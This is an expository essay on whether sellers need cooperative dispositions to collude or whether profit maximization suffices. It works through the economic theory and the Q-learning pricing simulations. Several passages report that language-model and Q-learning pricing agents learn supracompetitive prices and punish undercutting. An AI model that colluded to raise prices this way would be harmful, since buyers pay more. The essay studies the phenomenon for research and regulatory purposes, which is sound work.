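# Does collusion require cooperative dispositions, or is profit maximization enough?

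## What collusion and cooperative disposition mean

Collusion among sellers means keeping prices above the competitive level, at buyers' expense. The classic cases involve human managers and a secret agreement. Software now sets many prices too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped price about a third of 1,600 top products on Amazon. Economists and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask whether programs can collude without anyone telling them to, and whether a seller, human or artificial, has to care about its rivals for collusion to happen.

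In the simplest market where the question comes up, two sellers each pay 1 to supply a unit and charge 1.93. Either could drop its price to 1.66 tomorrow, draw customers away from the other and earn about 22 percent more that day, but day after day neither does. Perhaps each expects that a cut would provoke a cut in return and cost more than it brought in. Perhaps neither has discovered that a cut would pay. Or perhaps each cares about the harm a cut would do to the other. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ask whether their own pricing programs keep prices high for the first reason or the second. An observer who sees only a run of high prices cannot tell which of the three explanations is right.

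### Competitive prices and collusive ones

Calling a price high requires a benchmark. The *Nash price* is the price at which no seller can raise its profit in a single round by changing only its own price. The *joint-monopoly price* maximizes the sellers' combined profit, so it is the price a single owner of both shops would charge. Any price above the Nash price is *supracompetitive*, however it came about.

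A price above cost is not a sign of collusion, because the Nash price can itself be above cost. In the textbook model of price competition, known as Bertrand competition, the Nash price equals cost when the products are identical and the sellers have equal costs, because every buyer goes to the cheapest seller. But as Bichler and colleagues explain, when buyers see some difference between the products, each seller can charge a little more without losing every buyer, so the Nash price is above cost.

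In *explicit collusion*, sellers communicate or agree to keep prices above the Nash price. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) gives the example of two widget merchants who meet in a tavern to discuss raising their prices together. In *tacit collusion*, sellers neither communicate nor agree, and prices stay high because of how each seller responds to the other. The OECD's definition, which Bichler and colleagues quote, adds that each participant decides "its own profit-maximizing strategy independently of its competitors". Sellers can fit this definition without caring about each other's welfare, but it takes theory and experiment to establish whether such sellers can keep prices high.

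### The market in most of the experiments

Much of the experimental work on pricing programs uses one artificial market. Calvano and colleagues adopted it to study Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, then gave the pricing decisions to language models, and Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, and Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, kept the same set-up. In each round every seller $i$ sets a price $p_i$, and the share of buyers who choose its product is

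$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{(a-p_j)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Economists call this logit demand. Each product has an appeal, its quality $a$ minus its price, and the exponentials turn appeal into a share of the buyers. The last term in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. The parameter $\mu$ measures how different the products seem to buyers. When it is close to zero, almost everyone buys from the cheaper seller even if the price gap is tiny. More buyers stay with the more expensive seller as $\mu$ grows. A seller's profit is $(p_i - c)\,q_i$, where $c$ is the cost per unit. The usual settings are $a = 2$, $a_0 = 0$, $\mu = 0.25$ and $c = 1$.

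With two sellers, these settings give a Nash price of about 1.47 and a joint-monopoly price of about 1.93 (Garra derives 1.4729 and 1.9250). The joint-monopoly price is finite only because buyers can choose not to buy, a point that *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) makes explicit. If everyone had to buy from one of the two sellers, the sellers could raise their prices together without limit and lose no customers.

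Raw prices do not compare well across experiments, since the benchmarks move with the number of sellers. In Lee's version with four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the joint-monopoly price 2.05. Researchers therefore usually report a collusion index,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit at the Nash price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the joint-monopoly price. An index of 0 means Nash profit and an index of 1 means joint-monopoly profit. Suppose that both sellers charge 1.70. The demand formula gives each of them 43 percent of the buyers and a profit of 0.304. Nash profit is 0.223 and joint-monopoly profit 0.337, so $\Delta = (0.304 - 0.223)/(0.337 - 0.223)$, or about 0.71. The same calculation at other prices gives:

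| Price that both sellers charge | Buyers who buy nothing | Profit per seller | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (Nash) | 6% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 13% | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.93 (joint monopoly) | 27% | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.35 | 67% | 0.223 | 0 |
| 2.50 | 79% | 0.160 | −0.55 |

Δ measures profit, so it can be a misleading guide to prices. Sellers who charge 1.70, halfway between the Nash price and the joint-monopoly price, earn 71 percent of the extra profit because profit flattens out near its peak. Δ falls again once prices pass the joint-monopoly level. At 2.35, two thirds of the buyers have left and sellers earn the same profit as under competition, so Δ is 0. Someone who saw only the index would read this as healthy competition, although buyers are worse off than under a monopolist.

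Lee found this in markets made up entirely of one GPT model, which captured none of the monopoly gain because their prices had drifted above the joint-monopoly level. Lee therefore reports a price index alongside Δ, and Garra works with prices directly, as a percentage above the Nash price. Small positive values of Δ can also mislead. The Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues choose from 15 prices that don't include the exact Nash price, so two sellers who merely round it up to the next available price would score about 0.12.

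### High prices, or high prices with something behind them

Suppose that Δ comes out at 0.7. Researchers disagree about whether that is enough to speak of collusion.

Some define collusion by its outcome. Fish and colleagues adopt a deliberately broad definition from Abada, Harrington, Lambin and Meylahn, under which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. The argument for this definition is that buyers pay the high price whatever its cause. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites that argument and uses "collusion" in the same broad sense, but warns that collusion in the narrower sense is a different phenomenon.

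Calvano and colleagues follow the economist Joseph Harrington in using "collusion" in the narrower sense, only for prices that rest on a *reward-punishment strategy*: a seller keeps its price high while its rivals do and cuts it after a rival undercuts. A researcher can test for this by forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the other responds. Calvano and colleagues insist on such a strategy because high prices would probably not last if the programs had simply failed to find anything better. A firm could then earn more by switching to a better program. The paper points to an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Output fell below the Nash level, as it would under collusion, but it fell even further when the programs were short-sighted and had no memory of past actions. Programs without memory cannot punish anyone, so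 it is hard to call their behavior collusion in this sense.

The strategy definition has a drawback too, because it can leave out lasting harm. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learning sellers that lock in a high price permanently with no punishment anywhere in their behaviour, so a test for punishment would not detect them. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) constructs a model that closes every channel for explicit or implicit collusion, yet joint-monopoly outcomes keep recurring.

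The choice of definition also changes the question about dispositions. If two sellers keep prices high purely out of regard for each other, they are colluding under the outcome definition. They are not colluding under the strategy definition if neither would ever retaliate against a price cut.

Competition law generally requires an agreement among the sellers. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2018) argues that collusion by fully autonomous pricing programs does not currently violate Section 1 of the US Sherman Act. In *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Brambilla (2025) discusses a corresponding gap in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

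### Caring about other people's payoffs

A seller has a cooperative disposition if it gives weight to other people's payoffs for their own sake, not only for their effect on its own profit. The weight it puts on its rivals' profits is α. At α = 0 it considers only its own profit, and at α = 1 a rival's profit counts as much as its own. A rivalistic seller has a negative α and will give up some of its own profit to make a competitor do worse. In the two-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.93 to 1.66 gains 0.074 in profit and lowers the other's profit by 0.138. A seller with an α above roughly 0.54 would reject that cut even if the market closed for good the next day, though smaller cuts would still tempt it.

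A seller who cares about other people may also care about buyers, and so put a weight γ on what they gain. A large γ is a reason to keep prices low, so it is far from obvious that a kinder seller is more collusive.

Researchers estimate such weights with tasks that remove other reasons to be generous. These tasks measure *prosociality*, a general term for the willingness to give up some of one's own payoff for others.

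The dictator game is the simplest of these tasks. One participant receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The stranger cannot reject the split or give anything in return, so the participant cannot profit from giving.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players who will not meet again decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does. A player who expects the other to cooperate gives up 2 by cooperating and gives the other 3 more, which makes sense only if α is at least 2/3. A player who expects the other to defect gives up 1 by cooperating and gives the other 4 more, so an α of 1/4 is enough. Because the choice depends on a player's beliefs about the other as well as concern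 for them, the game measures that concern less clearly than the dictator game does.

Social value orientation tasks ask participants to choose between ways of splitting payoffs between themselves and another person, at varying rates of exchange. A participant who gives up 10 so that the other gains 20 reveals an α of at least 0.5. A common version converts the average amounts for self and other into an angle. The angle is clearly positive for people who sacrifice for others, near zero for people who care only about their own payoff, and negative for people who give up some of their own payoff to keep the other behind.

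The standard versions of these tasks have no buyer, so a generous score could reflect concern for rivals, for customers or for both. Concern for rivals would push a seller's price up, and concern for customers would push it down. A score also doesn't make sense for every kind of seller. A researcher can describe a dictator game to a language model and record its answer, but a typical Q-learning program has only its own profit in its objective, so its α is zero by construction.

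### Patience and skill

Some sellers hold back for reasons other than concern, such as patience. Economists express patience as a discount factor δ, the weight a seller gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. A patient seller with α = 0 may well pass up a gain today to protect its own profit next month, but it would still keep the whole sum in a dictator game.

Researchers use the term "cooperative dispositions" differently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes caring more for future rewards among the cooperative dispositions that designers might want to give AI agents, along with motives such as an aversion to inequality. That grouping is sensible enough for someone trying to prevent conflict between agents. But it would count every far-sighted profit maximizer as cooperative, so it would settle by definition whether collusion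 needs concern for others.

A separate concept, *strategic capability*, is the ability to predict how others will respond and plan accordingly. A seller needs some of it to see that a price cut may start a price war. Fish and colleagues discuss a study of human managers by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with high cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high. Those with lower skills favoured undercutting, overestimated what it would earn them, got into more price wars and made less profit. The preference for high prices, which might look like goodwill towards competitors from the outside, went with being better at the job. As Fish and colleagues stress, this is a correlation and does not show that skill caused the higher prices.

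### What it would take for disposition to matter

The claim that collusion depends on cooperative dispositions can mean several things, and different evidence counts against each.

A disposition is *necessary* for collusion if collusion never occurs without it. One well-documented market in which purely selfish sellers collude would show that a cooperative disposition is not necessary. A disposition is *sufficient* if sellers who have it always collude, so one market of prosocial sellers who price competitively would show that prosociality is not sufficient. A disposition is *predictive* if knowing whether sellers have it changes the odds of collusion, which a single market cannot confirm or refute. Smoking is the standard example of a risk factor that is only predictive. Some people who never smoked get lung cancer and most smokers do not, but smokers get it far more often.

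Suppose that 40 out of 100 markets with prosocial sellers end up colluding, and 20 out of 100 markets with selfish sellers do. Prosociality is then neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion, but it doubles the risk, so a regulator who could measure it would find it useful. If prosociality were necessary, the regulator could also ignore any market whose sellers scored as selfish. With these numbers, that policy would miss a third of the colluding markets.

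A prosociality score could also predict collusion without prosociality causing it. Prosocial sellers might collude more often because they are more patient, or because whatever makes a language model share money in a dictator game also makes it better at foreseeing a price war. In either case, making the sellers more selfish would not prevent collusion.

Some researchers think self-interest is enough to explain high prices, because patient sellers who can see each other's prices will keep them up if each expects retaliation for undercutting. Critics of the simulations reply that many of the high prices are failures of learning, which happen when programs stop trying alternatives too early. Others hold that dispositions matter and that some sellers are more inclined than others to keep prices high. Lee describes language models this way, but uses "disposition" to include habits such as opening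 at a high price or following a rival's price cuts, which need not involve concern for anyone. It may also matter whether the sellers are the same. In a *homogeneous market*, every seller runs the same algorithm or model, which could make rivals' responses easier to predict. Finally, collusion may depend mostly on strategic capability, in which case the most skilful sellers would be the most likely to collude, regardless of any concern for each other.

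## Why selfish sellers can keep prices high

Economists could explain collusion among purely selfish sellers long before software set any prices. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, assumed that firms care only about profit. Such firms would like to share a monopolist's profit, but each would earn even more by secretly cutting its own price while the others kept theirs high. Stigler thought that cartel members have to enforce any agreement that is profitable to break, rather than rely on goodwill. They do this mainly by detecting price cuts and matching them, so that a cut wins few customers.

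Stigler had in mind firms that had agreed on their prices. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, studied players who repeat a game forever (a "supergame") without a binding agreement. Everyone keeps to the profitable arrangement until somebody deviates, and then everyone plays the one-round Nash equilibrium forever. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate Friedman's result that this strategy can support any outcome all the players prefer to the Nash equilibrium, provided they are patient enough.

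### An example with two sellers

Take two sellers with no costs. Seller $i$ charges $p_i$, its rival charges $p_j$, and seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = 1 - p_i + 0.5\,p_j$$

A seller loses sales when it raises its own price, and gains half as many when its rival raises its price by the same amount. Its profit is $p_i q_i$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives the seller's best price for any price the rival might charge:

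$$p_i = \frac{1 + 0.5\,p_j}{2}$$

At the Nash price, each seller's price is the best response to the other's. This gives $p = 2/3$, and each seller earns about 0.444. If both charge the same price $p$, each earns $p(1 - 0.5p)$, which is largest at the joint-monopoly price of $p = 1$, where each earns 0.5. But a seller whose rival charges 1 does best by charging 0.75. It then earns 0.5625, and the rival's profit drops to 0.375.

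If the sellers met only once, both would want to undercut. Suppose instead that they meet every period and follow Friedman's strategy. Each charges 1 as long as both have always charged 1, and charges 0.67 forever after any other price. A seller that keeps to 1 earns 0.5 now, 0.5 next period (worth 0.5δ today), 0.5 in the period after that (worth 0.5δ²) and so on, which adds up to $0.5/(1-\delta)$. A seller that undercuts earns 0.5625 once and 0.444 in every later period. Undercutting does not pay if

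$$\frac{0.5}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 0.5625 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\times 0.444$$

Multiplying through by $1-\delta$ and rearranging gives

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{0.5625 - 0.5}{0.5625 - 0.444} = \frac{9}{17} \approx 0.53$$

So a seller that undercuts gains 0.0625 today and loses 0.056 in every period from tomorrow on. If it weights tomorrow's profit at least 53 percent as much as today's, the weighted losses add up to at least as much as the gain. Concern for the rival would make undercutting less tempting, but both sellers here have no such concern (α = 0) and still keep the price at 1.

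The threat also has to be believable. In this example, a selfish seller would carry out the punishment because once it expects its rival to charge 0.67, its own most profitable price is also 0.67. It doesn't need to be angry or care about fairness. Harsher punishments are harder to make believable, since a seller that cuts its price below 0.67 to hurt its rival also hurts itself. Fudenberg and Maskin deal with this by having the players punish anyone who fails to punish.

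Even the mild version is open to an objection. After an undercut, both sellers would earn more by returning to 1 than by charging 0.67 forever. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players who can renegotiate may therefore never carry out such a punishment, and a seller that foresees this has less reason not to undercut. They find that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain. The objection is strongest when sellers can talk to each other, since sellers in tacit collusion would have to return to the high price without talking.

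### How much patience it takes

A δ of 0.53 is a low requirement. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) convert discount factors into interest rates with the formula $\delta = 1/(1+R)$ in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. By that formula, the sellers in the example could keep the price at 1 even if the interest rate were 89 percent per period. At ordinary interest rates, a seller that revises its price every day has a δ very close to 1. In the logit market from the previous section, the same threshold calculation gives about 0.39, and experimenters usually set δ at 0.95 in that market.

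Less patient sellers can still collude at a lower price. The table shows the same calculation for other prices the two sellers might try to maintain. In each case, the punishment is a permanent return to 0.67.

| Price both sellers maintain | Profit each | Best undercut | Profit from undercutting | Smallest δ that deters it | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.455 | 0.675 | 0.456 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
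| 0.80 | 0.480 | 0.700 | 0.490 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.725 | 0.526 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.5625 | 0.53 | 1 |

Sellers with a δ of only 0.22 can capture 64 percent of the extra profit from monopoly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that the required patience always rises with the price for linear demand of this kind. Its model lets a seller undercut only by dropping to the Nash price, which would make the threshold in the last row 0.50 instead of 0.53.

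The threshold also depends on the market. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when products are identical, a seller that undercuts slightly takes every customer, and the threshold for $n$ sellers is $1 - 1/n$. Two sellers need a δ of 0.5 and three need 0.67, because with more sellers, each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to gain by undercutting. At a δ of 0.6, two such sellers could keep the monopoly price, while three would have to sell at cost, even though the sellers are equally selfish in both cases.

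### What the sellers need besides self-interest

When δ is zero, sellers maximize only the current period's profit, and none of the high prices in the table survives. If both sellers start at 1 and each keeps choosing the best reply to the other's last price, they cut to 0.75, then 0.69, then 0.67. Keppo and colleagues saw a similar difference between pairs of language models told to be patient and pairs told to be short-sighted. So the claim that profit maximization is enough for collusion assumes that sellers value future profit as well as current profit.

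The sellers must also have no known last meeting. If both know that period 100 is the last, neither can be punished later for undercutting in it, so both will charge 0.67 whatever happened before. Undercutting in period 99 therefore can't be punished either, so they charge 0.67 then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain ending is less of a problem, because a seller that thinks each meeting may be the last just gives less weight to the next one, which amounts to a lower δ.

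Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often cooperate anyway in long games with a known end. One explanation depends on what sellers believe about each other's dispositions. Suppose there is a small chance that the rival is "irrational", for example that it would keep its price up until someone undercut it, even when this cost it money. A selfish seller may then gain by keeping its own price up for most of the game, both to profit from such a rival and to avoid revealing that it is selfish. This can happen even if both sellers are entirely selfish, as long as neither can be sure that the other is. However, Fudenberg and Maskin show that the outcome depends on which kind of irrationality the players suspect. Varying the kind can produce essentially any outcome that a game without end allows, even when the chance of irrationality is tiny.

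Finally, sellers have to notice undercutting, the problem that occupied Stigler most. If each customer who gets a secret discount has a 1 percent chance of revealing it to a rival, a seller that offers it to 100 customers has a 63 percent chance of being caught, and one that offers it to 1,000 is almost certain to be caught. Stigler predicted that collusion would work better against many small buyers than against a few large ones, and best against governments that open sealed bids in public.

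When sellers cannot see each other's prices at all, they have to infer cheating from lost business. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing dice against someone whose die may be loaded. Losing 20 of 50 rounds when chance would give 15 might be bad luck, but losing 400 of 1,000 is not. Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before a rival became suspicious. With two sellers and 20 regular buyers, 95 percent of whom normally return to their usual supplier, the cheat could add 6.9 percent to its sales. With 400 buyers it could add only 1.5 percent, because luck evens out over more customers.

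Collusion requires more patience when sellers have poor information, and Keppo and colleagues derive a formula for how much more. By this formula, the threshold in the two-seller example rises from 0.53 to 0.69 if the rival notices an undercut half the time, and to 0.92 if it notices one time in ten.

### Price wars that nobody deserves

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied selfish firms that cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating, meaning that another firm overproduced, or to weak demand. The firms in their model choose how much to produce and see only the market price. They restrict output until the price drops below a set trigger, then all produce at the Nash level for a fixed time before restricting output again.

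In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work this out, so when the price drops they all know that weak demand caused it. They start the price war anyway, because otherwise overproducing would carry no risk and every firm would do it.

In Green and Porter's model, price wars help keep collusion going, so recurrent wars in price data do not necessarily mean that a cartel is failing. Observers had often read them that way, and some concluded that regulators need not intervene. In Green and Porter's example, a cartel has a 2.5 percent chance of triggering a price war in any normal week. Each war lasts ten weeks, so the cartel fights about once a year and colludes the rest of the time. These numbers are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s, though Green and Porter present this as presumptive evidence, not proof.

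A kinder disposition could make collusion harder when sellers can't see each other's prices. *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly* (Green, Marshall and Marx, 2013) describes two makers of plastic bags that each expect to win 250 of 500 contracts in a normal quarter. One wins only 125 and can't tell whether demand was weak or its rival undercut it. If it always gave the rival the benefit of the doubt, the rival could undercut it without facing retaliation.

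### Competition is an equilibrium too

The argument so far shows that selfish sellers can sustain high prices once each expects the other to do the same, but not that they will come to expect this. In the two-seller example with δ = 0.9, charging 1 under threat of retaliation is an equilibrium. So is charging 0.67 in every period regardless of what happens, because a seller that expects this of its rival can do no better than charge 0.67 itself.

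There are many other equilibria. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any "individually rational" payoffs, meaning that each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this holds for two players who discount the future, even if the players must have an incentive to carry out every punishment. In the example, the worst a seller can do to its rival is to charge nothing. The rival then does best by charging 0.5, which earns it 0.25. So two very patient sellers could each end up with any average profit from just above 0.25 to 0.5, or from about −3.5 to 1 on the collusion index. The theory therefore allows perfect collusion, ordinary competition and endless price war in the same market. As Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge, it identifies the possible equilibria but does not predict which one will emerge.

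In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2007) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. As participants gained experience, they cooperated less when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but they did not always cooperate more when it could. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of many such experiments, reports that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium. Patience therefore seems to make collusion possible and more likely, but does not guarantee it.

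The first seller to try a high price takes a risk. Suppose each seller in the example must choose between Friedman's strategy and charging 0.67 forever. A seller that opens at 1 against a rival charging 0.67 earns 0.333 in that period instead of 0.444. The risk is worth taking only if the seller thinks the rival is likely enough to open at 1 too. That probability must be at least 80 percent when δ is 0.6, 20 percent when it is 0.9, and 10 percent when it is 0.95. Two equally selfish and patient sellers could therefore behave differently because one is more optimistic about its rival.

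Sellers who want to collude still have to settle on a price. Green and colleagues imagine two petrol stations facing each other in a small town. Each can see the other's prices, and each knows that the best joint price is between $2.90 and $3.00 a gallon. Without talking, they might settle on $2.90, while a brief conversation could get them to $3.00. Green and colleagues conclude that folk theorems explain how sellers can run a collusive arrangement but not how they start one. Petrol stations in Quebec and Ontario phoned each other to agree on prices, which suggests that they did not expect to do as well without talking. Green and Porter likewise found it natural to assume that firms would need an explicit agreement to set up a scheme as complicated as the one they modelled.

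Sellers who cannot talk need some other way to arrive at the same expectation. They may settle on what game theorists call a focal point, a price that stands out because it is a round number or because everyone has charged it for years. Or one seller may raise its price first and wait for the others to follow. Dispositions could matter here, even though they are not needed to keep the price high afterwards. If self-interest leaves a seller undecided about whether to start with a high price, concern for a rival might lead it to do so, but so might optimism or habit.

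Learning matters because sellers in an equilibrium already have complete plans and correct expectations about each other, while a program that learns by trial and error starts with neither. It has to find high prices by experimenting and discover that undercutting brings retaliation, even though its rival may not yet have learned to retaliate.

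## Pricing programs that learn high prices by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether such programs can arrive at high prices on their own. They had Q-learning programs set prices against each other in the logit market for hundreds of thousands of periods. The programs could not communicate, and each received only its own profit as feedback. They still earned most of the extra profit that a monopolist would make.

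### How a Q-learning program sets its price

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price it could charge. The number in each cell, called Q, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price in that situation and then charging the price with the highest estimate in every later period. In this market there are 15 possible prices, and a situation is the pair of prices that the two sellers charged last period, so the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

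In each period the program goes to the row for the current situation and usually charges the price with the highest number. It then collects its profit and revises the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p) = (1-\eta)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p) + \eta\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $p$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit earned and $s'$ the situation that results. The square brackets contain a fresh estimate, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best option in the new situation. The learning rate η sets how much weight the fresh estimate gets. (Most papers write the learning rate as α, which stands for concern for rivals here.)

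Take η = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, and suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. The program's table has 6.46 for charging 1.78 again, which is what a profit of 0.323 in every period is worth at this discount factor. It has 6.50 for cutting to 1.66 and lower numbers for everything else, so the program cuts. Its rival stays at 1.78, and the demand formula gives the program a profit of 0.352. In the new situation, where the program charged 1.66 and the rival 1.78, suppose the highest number in the row is only 6.15, because the rival has usually cut its own price at this point. The revised estimate for cutting is

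$$0.85 \times 6.50 + 0.15 \times (0.352 + 0.95 \times 6.15) \approx 6.45$$

This is just below 6.46, so the next time both sellers have charged 1.78, the program will charge 1.78 again. The cut also reduced the rival's profit from 0.323 to 0.257, but the program's calculation doesn't include the rival's profit.

A program that always charged the price that looked best would learn little about other prices, so each program picks a price at random in period $t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$. In the main experiment, β is 0.000004, so this probability falls from 100 percent at the start to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million. Each program therefore learns against a rival that behaves almost randomly at first and becomes more predictable over time.

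Under certain conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to eventually find the best policy in an environment that stays the same. This guarantee doesn't hold when the environment includes another program that is also learning, so Calvano and colleagues had to run simulations to see how the programs would end up setting prices.

### How high the prices went

The 15 prices were evenly spaced from 1.43, slightly below the Nash price, to 1.97, slightly above the joint-monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration decay and ran 1,000 sessions for each. They counted a session as finished when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods in a row. Nearly all sessions finished, taking from 400,000 to several million periods. That is a long time even for a shop that reprices every few minutes, and *Artificial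 Collusion*, a critique in the journal *Management Science*, objects that such timescales are irrelevant to a firm's objective.

The collusion index Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 across all the combinations. Prices almost always ended up above the Nash price but rarely reached the joint-monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues then fixed the learning rate at 0.15 and varied the market:

| Market | Δ |
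|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| One seller's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| One seller's cost is a quarter of the other's | 0.71 |
| Demand goes up and down at random (larger shocks) | 0.70 |
| δ of 0.35 instead of 0.95 | 0.16 |

In theory, collusion is harder with more sellers, but part of the fall in Δ here comes from poorer learning. With four sellers the table has more than 750,000 cells, but the programs explored no more than before. When Calvano and colleagues let three sellers explore more, Δ rose to about 0.75.

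Unequal costs reduced collusion less than economists usually expect, and the seller with the higher cost did surprisingly well. When its cost was twice its rival's, the ratio of its profit to its Nash profit was about 27 percent higher than the rival's ratio. Neither program's calculations include the other's profit, so this result does not reflect leniency towards a weaker competitor.

The last row of the table matters most for the self-interest view. Under Friedman's strategy, sellers in this market need a δ of about 0.39 to keep the joint-monopoly price. When δ was 0.35, Δ was only slightly above the 0.12 that two sellers would get by rounding the Nash price up. Programs without a memory of last period's prices also made little more than that. So the programs priced more or less competitively when δ was too low for collusion or when they had no way to punish. Calvano and colleagues infer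 that the high prices elsewhere come from something more sophisticated than failing to discover undercutting. However, Δ rose slightly again as δ fell below 0.35, which doesn't fit this pattern. They suspect that a lower δ also changes how fast the programs effectively learn.

### Forcing a program to undercut

Calvano and colleagues also directly tested how the programs responded to a price cut. Once a session had settled, they forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period. Then they let both programs follow their tables again and recorded the prices.

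When both programs had settled at 1.78 and the researchers forced one of them down to 1.66, the rival cut its price in the next period by about 13 percent on average, to around 1.54. The program that had undercut could have gone back to 1.78 in that period but lowered its price further, to about 1.58. Prices then climbed back to their old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. Undercutting cost the program about 3 percent of its discounted profit. Across all sessions, the one-period cut that looked best in the short run was unprofitable overall more than 95 percent of the time.

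The punishment the programs learned is short and fairly mild, with prices that stay above the Nash level. They never learned Friedman's strategy of permanent retaliation. Calvano and colleagues explain that while programs are still exploring, one of them will sooner or later undercut by accident, and permanent retaliation would then trap both at low prices.

Calvano and colleagues use the programs' response to a very small price cut as evidence of collusion. If one program drops from 1.78 to 1.74, both go to around 1.55 in the next period, much further down than the original cut. A system that simply settles back after a disturbance would also return to its old prices, but this further drop is hard to explain that way and makes sense as punishment. Punishment was also harsher where profits were higher, with a correlation of 0.76 across the combinations of learning rate and exploration.

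They also calculated the most profitable response to each program's final strategy. In about half of the sessions of the main experiment, neither program could have earned more by playing differently, given its rival's strategy. On average, the programs gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit by not playing the best response. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found the punishment in every run that ended in equilibrium play, so it is not a product of averaging over many sessions.

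*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) replicates this pattern but disputes what it means. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market. When they forced one program to undercut the other, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs. When they instead forced one program to *raise* its price to the joint-monopoly level, in 960 pairs the rival still lowered its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51. Punishing a competitor for raising its price would be odd, though a strategy that punishes every departure from the usual price is possible in theory.

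The return to high prices is also weak evidence of punishment. In nine out of ten pairs of programs, prices returned to the same level from any starting point, so they would have returned after an undercut whether or not the low prices had been a punishment.

The most damaging result comes from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who found that in all but one of 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by departing from its strategy. They confirm that the standard one-period price cut does not raise profit in 92 percent of pairs. But the best possible departure against a rival's fixed strategy may be a longer series of prices, and they calculated that it raised profit by 17.5 percent on average.

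That is far from the 0.2 percent that Calvano and colleagues report. Differences in training may explain some of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods. They also trained five pairs in the original way as a check, but that is a small sample. The forced-deviation test shows at least that an obvious price cut is unprofitable. Equilibrium collusion requires that *no* deviation be profitable, which a test of one-period cuts cannot establish.

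### Sellers who take turns

In all these simulations the sellers set their prices at the same time. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) had two Q-learning programs take turns. Their products are identical and cost nothing to make, so every buyer goes to the cheaper seller, and the joint-monopoly price is 0.5. Each program chooses from seven prices between 0 and 1 based only on its rival's current price, so its table has just 49 cells.

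Of 1,000 runs, 667 ended in what Klein calls a collusive equilibrium, meaning that profits were above the competitive benchmark and neither program could do better against the other's strategy. In 241 of these, the programs charged the joint-monopoly price of 0.5. Klein applied the forced-deviation test to these 241 runs. The undercut set off a price war that cost the undercutting program more than it had gained, and after a few periods the price jumped back to 0.5.

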